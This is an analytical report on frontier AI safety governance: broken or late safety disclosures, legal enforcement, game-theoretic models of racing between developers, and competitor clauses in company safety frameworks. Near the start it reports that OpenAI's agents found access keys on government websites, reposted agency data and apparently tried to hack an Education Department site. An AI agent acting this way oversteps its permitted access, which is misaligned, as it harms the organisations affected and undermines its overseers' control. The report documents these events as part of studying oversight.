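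Outsiders could check more when OpenAI's agents used other organizations' computers. On September 25 the company disclosed that agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer. In one case they found access keys for Department of Education data, and in another they reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. Both agencies issued statements, with the commission saying that no nonpublic information had been accessed and the department saying it had found no evidence of any effect on its website or databases. Transluce, an organization that evaluates AI, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department site, which OpenAI did not confirm.

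The pause is still some evidence of care. As far as is publicly known, no regulator ordered it, whereas the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic's Fable 5 suspended within days of its release in June. Any company might have stopped the faulty run, but a careless one could have patched the gap and continued the others. OpenAI also published an embarrassing account of its mistake. But it was under pressure from lawmakers and had just admitted to several other incidents, so continuing would also have put its reputation at risk. The pause was also necessary partly because earlier repairs had failed. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

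Three days after the wider halt, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". If developers published such documents, outsiders could compare the stated assumptions with later incidents. In September they could make that comparison only because OpenAI quoted the assumption that had failed.

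### Missing and late safety reports

Outsiders can most easily catch a company breaking a promise to publish something. Developers usually release a new model with a model card or system card, a document that describes how they tested it and what risks they found. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card, despite having committed to share evaluation results. xAI published one the following month. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April with no card at all, saying the model was not a frontier model.

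Customers who adopt a model in its first weeks can't use a report that arrives afterwards. Publishing the report late also harms the developer very little, whereas waiting for it would have delayed sales.

Several companies that signed the 2024 Seoul pledge never published the safety framework it required. Stelling and colleagues counted six, including Mistral and Zhipu, and the Future of Life Institute found that those two still had none in July 2026. A company's overall grade does not always reveal such a broken pledge. The institute scored Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, higher than xAI, which had published a framework, and attributed Z.ai's rating largely to Chinese regulation.

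Frontier developers have also been disclosing less, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which found that independent tests did not always confirm what they reported. Some developers' frameworks allow them to disclose less. The version of Google DeepMind's framework that Stelling and colleagues scored did not commit the company to publishing its test results, so a report that left out results would not have violated it. None of the 12 frameworks included a promise to let outside evaluators write their findings without interference.

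### When a promise becomes a legal duty

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a standard account of accountability with three conditions: someone can observe what a company does, a competent body can demand an explanation, and that body can impose consequences. Ratings and news reports help with observation. The other two usually require a law.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, publish a report by the time they release each new frontier model, tell the state about serious safety incidents, and explain any major change to their frameworks. A model card published three weeks late could now be a violation. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic took in every twelve minutes during the first nine months of 2026. The publicity of a court case would probably hurt a company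 of that size more than the fine. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains unclear what would count as violating a framework. The attorney general would have little to enforce if a company had written only that it "may consider" a pause.

Companies can also limit their legal exposure by writing separate documents for legal compliance and voluntary commitments. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* set out how the company meets the Californian and European rules. OpenAI kept its older Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic had already published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, but Stelling and colleagues scored the company's voluntary policy instead because it was more comprehensive. If regulators treat only the compliance document as binding, the more ambitious promises remain voluntary.

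The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. A developer can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, which obliges it to give its framework to the EU's AI Office, so officials may see details that the public doesn't. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the Act still applies to the company.

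The EU's penalties are far larger than California's. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, roughly OpenAI's run rate, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. A fine that large could make breaking a pledge more expensive than delaying a release by a few weeks.

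Consumer protection law can apply to promises that no AI law covers. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose claims would mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated an earlier order by deceiving users about their control over personal information. In 2025 the commission required DoNotPay, which sold an AI "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000 because it had not tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer.

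A similar case against a frontier developer would be strongest if the company had described tests it never ran. A promise to pause if some danger arises later is harder to challenge, because the company may have meant it at the time. The commission would also have to show that the claim mattered to customers. Showing this was straightforward when the claim concerned Facebook users' own data, but would be harder for a safeguard that mainly protects people who never bought the product.

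## Why competition pushes companies to weaken safety

Competition gives companies a reason to break their safety pledges, even though doing so can bring fines and bad publicity. This can lead to a race to the bottom, in which every company cuts its tests short even though all of them would be better off if they all waited. Economists and AI researchers study this pressure with mathematical models of races.

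### A race between development teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Their model has four main quantities:

- **Number of teams (n).**
- **Capability (c):** a team's skill at building AI, a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. The larger µ is, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking.
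- **Safety (s):** the level of precautions a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- **Enmity (e):** how much a team minds a rival's success. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Precautions slow a team down, so a team with capability c and safety level s scores c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's safety level affects the risk of disaster, so the losing teams' precautions do not reduce it.

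Suppose that no team knows how capable it or any other team is. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by an amount that doesn't depend on how many rivals it has. The cut also makes its own AI more dangerous, but that costs the team something only if it would have won anyway, which happens one time in n. As more teams join, the benefit of cutting safety stays the same and the expected cost shrinks. The resulting risk is

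chance of disaster = 1 − µ / (e × n),

or zero if µ is at least e × n. With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams take full precautions, while five teams face a 60 percent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity between the five teams reduces it to 20 percent.

More information usually makes the race more dangerous. The paper's formulas give these results for µ = 2 and e = 1:

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
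|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, because it has little chance of winning otherwise. When every team's capabilities are public, the leading team takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, which is very few if the runner-up is close behind.

However, extra teams can make the race safer when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that gambled. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, for example, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

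The model leaves out much of what frontier developers do. Its teams choose their safety level once, sell nothing before the race ends, and can't respond to one another.

### Three companies that share one danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models three companies during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company uses a fixed 5 percent of its computing capacity for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research (making models stronger) and serving customers. At full speed, capability research gets 50 percent of capacity, customers get 45 percent, and the period lasts 18 months.

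The danger is that people lose control of an AI. Running a capable model carries some risk every month, and each gain in capability from training a stronger one adds more. Safety knowledge reduces both risks. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts all later risk to about 36 percent of what it would have been. A catastrophe at any one company wipes out the future profits of all three.

If they avoid a catastrophe, the companies share half of everything at stake equally and compete for the other half as a commercial prize. Finishing early improves a company's odds of winning the prize. A company that finishes one year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if all three finish together.

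### What a month of delay is worth

Delay is useful in this model because it gives safety research more time before each new capability arrives. Gan measures the "value of a month" by how much one more month of delay reduces cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk added up over the whole period. A value of 1 percent means that the total falls by 0.01. If safety research made no progress, the value would be negative, because waiting would only prolong the exposure to risk.

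If all three companies could agree to wait another month, one of them would still win the prize, but future profits would arrive a month later and be worth 0.25 percent less. The companies should therefore accept the delay if it reduces cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percent.

A company that waits alone loses the same 0.25 percent, plus about 2.5 percent because its odds of winning the prize get worse. Its delay also removes only a third as much danger, since its two rivals carry on as before. It therefore waits only if

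value of a month ≥ 3 × (0.25% + 2.5%) = 8.25%.

Each competing company applies a standard of 8.25 percent, which is 33 times the 0.25 percent that a coordinated industry would apply. Between those two figures, each company refuses a delay that would leave all three better off.

### Why cutting research buys little time

Slowing down also takes a surprisingly large cut in research. With Gan's baseline numbers, the arrival date T, in months, for a company that puts x percent of its computing into capability research is given by

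2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1).

At full speed, x is 50 and T is 18. If the company halves its research share to 25 percent, the square root is 1.414 and the last bracket is 1.828. The right-hand side is then 3.586, or 2 to the power 1.842. Multiplying 1.842 by 12 gives 22.1 months, so the cut delays arrival by only about four months.

A pledge to halve the computing used for research could sound like a major sacrifice but change the arrival date very little. The cut would slow research by only 29 percent, and computing capacity doubles every six months, so a slower company would have more of it when it reached the later stages. Without that growth, the same cut would delay arrival to about 25.5 months. To arrive after 69 months, a company would have to reduce its research share to 0.06 percent, which is close to stopping research.

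### Racing compared with a common rule

Gan compares the race with a common rule, a single research share that binds every company and maximizes their joint profits.

| Situation | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, no advantage in the contest from speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
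| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Making the prize independent of speed would by itself achieve 63 of those points, or 91 percent of the reduction. But if each company first had to count all the harm its speed causes to the others, ending the contest for the prize would account for only 39 percent of the reduction. The average over the two orders is 65 percent. The contest and the uncounted harm amplify each other, and neither alone would produce research shares near 50 percent.

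One company's restraint reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than a common rule does. If a single company cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the common rule achieves. Most of this fall comes from the restrained company no longer adding danger itself, since the chance would drop to about 61 percent even if its rivals did not slow at all.

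This result supports making a pause conditional on what rivals do, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Still, a fall of 18 percentage points in the chance of a catastrophe is very large in absolute terms. Everyone shares that benefit, but the company that holds back reduces its own chance of winning the prize.

A voluntary promise by all three companies to go slowly would not last in the model either, because each could gain by speeding up again. Requiring more safety research would make development less dangerous, but the companies would respond with more capability research, which would offset part of the benefit. If each had to spend 25 percent of its computing on safety, they would raise capability research to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 percent. Agreements that cover safety checks but not speed, such as the White House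 Accord on Super Intelligence, therefore leave the race in place.

In theory, sharing discoveries would work better, because no company could get ahead if all of them published their capability research immediately. They would all slow to the pace set by the common rule. But companies publish late, keep some findings private, and have foreign rivals who could use what they publish.

### When rivals hold back without a rule

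In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor also paused. He answered, "I think so." Whether the companies could slow down together depends on how dangerous the race is and how well they can monitor one another.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and both companies face a shared risk of disaster whenever the leader's capability is ahead of safety knowledge. When the risk is low, both race. When it is high, they can sustain pacing, advancing no faster than safety knowledge, and constant racing is no longer stable. At intermediate risk, either outcome can persist, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

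In one example, of racing and pacing, only racing is stable when the risk measure is below 0.5, and only pacing is stable when it is above 1. At 0.9, both companies would prefer pacing, but a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start, so neither wants to move first. Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain. But if capabilities are already far ahead of safety, the leader may keep racing because safety would take too long to catch up.

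Secrecy makes pacing harder because a company can build up a lead by developing a stronger model internally before its rival notices and responds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access like an employee's, could help by revealing progress before a model's release. Armstrong and his colleagues found that information usually increases danger, but the teams in their model choose a safety level only once, so learning about a close rival only gives them a reason to cut safety. Companies that can respond to each other over time can also use information to check that a rival is holding back.

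Faster monitoring of rivals doesn't always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers companies that can stop only once and can't restart. When the danger is high enough, each wants to stop only if the other does too. If news of a stop travels slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. If it travels quickly, each may wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. If both think the other will probably never stop, they race in every equilibrium.

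*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that even an enormous potential disaster doesn't deter a company from deploying first. In its model, every competitor suffers the same catastrophe, so the risk cancels out of the company's decision. This reasoning fits a company that expects its rival to deploy regardless, but it is less convincing where one company's pause could lead the other to pause.

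### Whether more competitors make the race worse

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, more goes to speed and less to safety. Once there are enough companies, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do the company more harm than good. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a company would suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival anyway, so it may as well try to win.

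In this model, giving each company more resources always speeds up AGI. It also makes the outcome safer when there are few companies, because they can do more safety work, but more dangerous when there are many. The three economists also expect a company's rivals to slow down if it can credibly commit to moving cautiously. In Gan's model, rivals slow only a little even when one company holds back sharply, and they could speed up if it held back slightly and the prize were less valuable.

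Polborn (2025), however, found in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* that the main danger comes from having at least two competitors, and that additional ones make everyone less reckless. In that model, an unknown threshold separates safe activity from disaster, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity are stable. Safety pledges by the more careful companies would then do little to slow the race. Gan's result for extra companies also depends on the assumption that they share a fixed total danger. If each new company instead adds its own danger, companies may do less research as their number grows, although the overall risk still rises in the cases he calculated.

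### How people behave in a simulated race

These models assume that companies calculate their best move. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) instead analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race game in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff, but it increased the chance that they would suffer a setback after winning or tying. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

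The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They found no significant difference, and players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. A rival's most recent choice was a better predictor. After an unsafe one, the odds that a player would play unsafely were about 1.8 times as high in the fullest analysis.

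The evidence on falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for first-round choices. The researchers also looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed. The setback in the experiment hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone, so the experiment is better evidence that people copy a rival's unsafe choices than that they ignore a shared danger.

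### How far to trust Gan's numbers

Gan's figures describe a scenario, and many of the inputs are judgments. The 18-month takeoff, the 75 percent chance of catastrophe and the number of companies come from an example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing on capability research, then calculated how strongly the contest would have to reward speed for them to choose that share, so the model isn't evidence that real companies compete this hard.

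The contest explains less if AI is less dangerous. With a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, a common rule still reduces the risk to about 4 percent, but the contest explains only 44 percent of the gap on average. Below about 12 percent, companies would move at least as fast as assumed even without the contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, but these aren't directly comparable because they don't assume a full-speed takeoff.

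The common rule is also best only for the companies. It doesn't account for harm to everyone else or for what the public would gain from having better AI sooner, such as new medicines, so the 69-month figure is not an estimate of the best pace for society.

For companies that depend on sales, the most important omission is revenue from customers during the race. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper about one regulated company, does count the services that customers lose. It finds that moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any new capability. Customers would give up services worth about two months of average use, so a company with usage-based pricing would lose sales.

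The companion paper also casts doubt on the baseline's assumption about how computing is divided. In one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of computing spending is for uses other than serving paying customers, compared with 55 percent in the baseline. Using the developer's figures, Gan finds that taking computing from capability research would hurt customers less than taking it from the services they use.

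### What changes if unsafe companies lose customers

A market that punished unsafe conduct could weaken or even reverse the race. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models companies that share sales in proportion to their speed, except that if a company is found to be unsafe, nobody adopts its product and it earns nothing. If skipping precautions makes a company one and a half times as fast as a safe rival, its share of sales rises from 50 to 60 percent. Ignoring the money it saves on safety, the company then loses on average by skipping precautions if the chance of exposure exceeds one in six, or one in three if it becomes three times as fast. A company that expects a huge prize for winning might still take the risk.

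Customers' reactions could also change the results of Gan's race. The illustrative figures below add to his formula a gain or loss of customers, measured as a share of the company's value, for each month earlier that a company finishes.

| Effect of finishing a month earlier | Value of a month needed to wait | Research share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers add 0.8% | 10.7% | 95% | 81% |
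| No effect | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Customers take away 1.25% | 4.5% | 8% | 49% |
| Customers take away 2.5% | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |

A loss of 2.5 percent a month would cancel the advantage of speed in the contest. But the top row is probably closer to the present market, since businesses have mostly moved their spending towards the most capable models.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that markets give companies good reason to prevent small accidents, but too little reason to prevent catastrophes that hit outsiders. Trout proposes compulsory insurance as a remedy and works for a company that insures AI risks, although the company did not fund the research. Legal liability also gives companies too little reason to prevent catastrophes. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so its shareholders lose no more in a disaster that costs ten times what the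 company is worth than in one that just bankrupts it.

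## How safety policies are written to respond to rivals

A company that promises to stop work until its safeguards are ready could fall behind rivals that make no such promise. Several frontier developers have addressed this problem by adding a competitor clause to their safety frameworks. Such a clause makes a safeguard depend on what rivals do. Some clauses let a company weaken a safeguard if a rival has none, while others require it to improve a safeguard if a rival has a better one.

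Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has changed the most. It began in 2023 with a duty to pause, which the company dropped in 2026.

### Anthropic's original duty to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs) that required stronger protections for more dangerous models. The levels were modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as saying at the time that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more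 powerful models" if safety work fell behind.

The duty had exceptions from the start. The 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it risked catastrophe, after consulting governments. A footnote in version 2.0, from October 2024, added a broader exception, which allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's model would then add little to the total risk. In that case, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation.

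Anthropic also relaxed some details. Anthropic (2026) admits in its version history that it once finished a round of tests three days late. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed testing. In May 2025 it decided that its ASL-3 security standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model.

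Anthropic kept its central promise through these changes. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

### What version 3.0 put in its place

Anthropic replaced the duty on February 24, 2026, in the same week as its dispute with the Pentagon. It justified the change in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) by arguing that no single developer controls the total risk. If a careful developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

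The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its plans and recommendations are close for models that could help people with basic scientific training make known types of chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers (programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests). It expects these protections to meet its recommendation for the industry.

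Anthropic's recommendations for the industry and its plans for itself are much further apart for AI that can automate AI research. It recommends that a developer of such a model make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state couldn't use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also be able to show that no insider, including the chief executive, could misuse it. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep comprehensive logs of its AI development, and systematically test how its models behave. It says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

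Version 3.0 also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that Anthropic describes as public targets, "not hard commitments". One goal was to build an internal system that found at least as many ways around Anthropic's biological and chemical weapons safeguards as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that, by Anthropic's own assessment, the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic can change its goals, but it has promised to try not to lower one simply because it failed to reach it.

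Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a risk report explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic said it expected little harm from known misalignment, which means a model acting on goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic was supposed to stop work if a safeguard was missing under the old policy, but it can now continue if its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, find the reasons in the report good enough.

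Under its safety policy, Anthropic may argue that its model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose similar risks. The policy calls this a marginal risk analysis. If Anthropic makes this argument when the risk from the industry as a whole is high, it must publish what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and Anthropic's independent Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The rule that lets Anthropic continue because others have is easy to miss because it is outside the policy's appendix on competitors.

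### What Appendix A requires

The policy's Appendix A, "Commitments Related to Competitors", sets out three situations in which Anthropic takes on a duty because of its rivals.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do | Limit on the duty |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic is ahead.** It has a highly capable model or will imminently have one, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay development and deployment as needed until it can | Ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
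| **Competitors are careful.** Strong evidence shows that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can make such an argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can | Does not apply if even one of them lacks a strong argument |
| **A competitor has a better safeguard.** Strong evidence shows that it significantly reduces an important risk, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Does not necessarily require a delay |

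The appendix does not cover the case that worries Anthropic most, in which Anthropic and a competitor with weak safeguards are both about to develop a highly capable model. Anthropic has no duty to delay on the ground that it is clearly ahead, because it is not, and no duty to match its competitors, because that applies only when all of them are careful. It may continue, provided it publishes the required reports.

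Anthropic also judges the evidence itself, and it concedes that it often won't have enough information to know whether a situation applies. Anthropic is therefore less likely to have a duty when a rival keeps its safety work secret, even if that work is good.

Even a clear lead would not require a long pause under this rule. In November 2026, Amodei wrote that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a four-month lead and used it all on safety work, its duty to pause would end when its rivals caught up, even if the work was unfinished.

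### When a model counts as highly capable

The duties to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their effect on AI research. Under the current version, 3.4, of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), models reach this threshold if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also reach it if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research.

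Doubling the speed of progress means making two years of progress in one. Suppose in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power as the year before and get 3 times as much out of each unit, for a combined gain of 9 times. Two such years give a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times, so the speed has doubled when developers achieve that gain in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because twice the effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

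Version 3.4 also clarified that the threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other sources of progress decline enough that the overall pace stays the same. The earlier wording had left this case unclear. Anthropic excluded it because the threshold is meant to identify the start of runaway acceleration.

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it based this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on anything it had observed in current models. The filing does not include a date for the expected models or a figure for how much faster they would make progress.

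Outsiders could check some of this. The evaluator METR saw an unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures. METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing the company's forecasts for future models, so the public can't assess the basis of the November decision.

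It is unclear whether that decision triggers Appendix A, which applies only if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and one of the conditions about competitors also holds. It is doubtful that Anthropic has a clear lead. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, notes that in late November Google DeepMind credited AI self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

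The consequences would probably have been heavier under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which had a similar threshold for the speed of progress. Crossing it required at least an ASL-4 security standard, meant to stop states from stealing a model. Anthropic would have had to meet that standard, hold back, or use the footnote about less careful rivals. Under version 3.4, it has to carry out its own plans and report on them. It has told investors that it is still "evaluating the implications".

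### Other changes since February

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. Its policy web page, updated on December 2, still listed version 3.4 as current (Anthropic, 2026).

After readers complained that version 3.0 was unclear, Anthropic added in April that it remains free to pause even where the policy does not require it. The current text goes a little further and commits the company to "strongly consider pausing" if that would make its models safer. An outsider would struggle to show that Anthropic had failed to consider pausing, so this commitment adds little that anyone could enforce.

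The changes to outside review matter more. Since late April, the trust has been able to demand an external review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers Anthropic chooses. A review is compulsory if the report covers a highly capable model and omits too much for the public to judge its conclusions. Reviewers may publish their disagreements but not confidential information.

Fewer Anthropic employees now have a right to see the full reports. Version 3.0 promised unredacted copies to all staff with regular security clearance, while version 3.4 promises them only to at least 200 employees. Other cleared staff still get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said some information had become too sensitive to share widely as the company grew.

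### OpenAI's competitor clause

In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI published a version of its Preparedness Framework with an explicit competitor clause. The framework rates a dangerous capability "High" if it makes an existing route to severe harm easier and "Critical" if it opens a new one. The clause applies if another frontier developer builds or releases a system at either level without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's.

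OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then lower the safeguards it requires for that type of capability, but only under three conditions:

- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges that it is making the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

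The public notice makes this clause easier to check than a private decision to cut a test short. But the minimum the clause sets could be very low. If the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could drop most of its own and still be the stricter of the two. The first condition guards against that, but OpenAI decides whether its own model would add meaningful risk.

OpenAI's leadership makes such decisions with advice from an internal safety group, and a board committee can overrule them. OpenAI overhauled its safety controls in August 2026, so the clause may not remain in its 2025 form.

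### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 has a shorter and looser clause about competitors. The company wrote that some safeguards are much less effective unless every developer of dangerous models adopts them, and that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It did not specify how many rivals would have to fall short or promise to announce a change.

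Rivals can affect Meta's decisions under its February 2025 framework, although the framework has no explicit competitor clause. To measure risk, Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, meaning one that people could not carry out without the model. If a rival has already released a model that makes the same attack possible, Meta could conclude that its own model does not uniquely enable it.

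xAI's framework of August 2025 does not appear to have a competitor clause. It sets limits on certain tests, such as how often a model answers restricted questions about weapons, and lets the company release a model despite a bad result if it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. xAI can thus make an exception without pointing to anyone else's conduct.

Google, Meta and xAI have also published fuller documents as new laws took effect, so the table compares the companies' positions as of the dates shown.

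| Framework | How rivals can change the safeguards | Who decides | What the company must disclose | What minimum remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | It must delay in some cases if it is ahead or if its competitors are careful. It may cite rivals' risks as a reason to continue | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer. The board and trust must also approve if the comparison plays a major role | Its comparison with competitors and how that affected the decision | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological misuse |
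| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may lower a safeguard if a rival has a dangerous system without comparable ones | OpenAI's leadership, overseen by a board committee | The change, and information showing that it is still stricter than the rival | Stricter than the rival, with no meaningful rise in overall risk |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | It may not adopt protocols that others do not adopt | Internal governance bodies | Nothing specific to this case | None stated for this case |
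| Meta, February 2025 | No explicit clause, but a rival's model can reduce the risk Meta attributes to its own | A leadership team | Nothing specific to this case | No release of a model it rates high risk, and no further development of one it rates critical |
| xAI, August 2025 | No clause found | xAI's management | Nothing specific to this case | Its own test limits, with room for exceptions |

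### What happens if a rival is careless

In a hypothetical case, a rival releases a model that could help someone with an ordinary science degree make a biological weapon, and the model's safeguards are easy to bypass. Each of the five companies is about to release a model with the same ability.

Under the 2025 clause, OpenAI could weaken its safeguards in response to a rival's model. It would have to confirm the facts first, tell the public about the change, and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. To justify the change, it might argue that anyone planning an attack would use the rival's model anyway.

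Anthropic would have less freedom to respond, because it has said it will keep its ASL-3 protections whatever other companies do. Appendix A would not apply, since helping to make a known type of weapon does not make a model highly capable under Anthropic's definition. For automated AI research, however, Anthropic has committed only to its own plans. If that were the dangerous capability, it could build and release its model with weaker protection than it recommends for the industry, after explaining the decision in a risk report.

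Google DeepMind could decide that a costly safeguard was no longer worthwhile, and its framework would not require it to announce the decision. Meta could lower its own model's risk rating because the rival had already made the attack possible. xAI could go ahead if its model passed the tests or if the company judged the benefits large enough, just as it could before the rival's release.

The argument that one more dangerous model adds little risk is stronger when one company uses it than when several do. If four developers each weaken their safeguards because a rival's model is already available, an attacker has five models to choose from. Some may suit the attack better than the original, and closing off the first model would still leave the other four. Of the five frameworks, only OpenAI's has a clause requiring the company to keep its safeguards visibly stronger than those of the rival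 whose conduct it cites.

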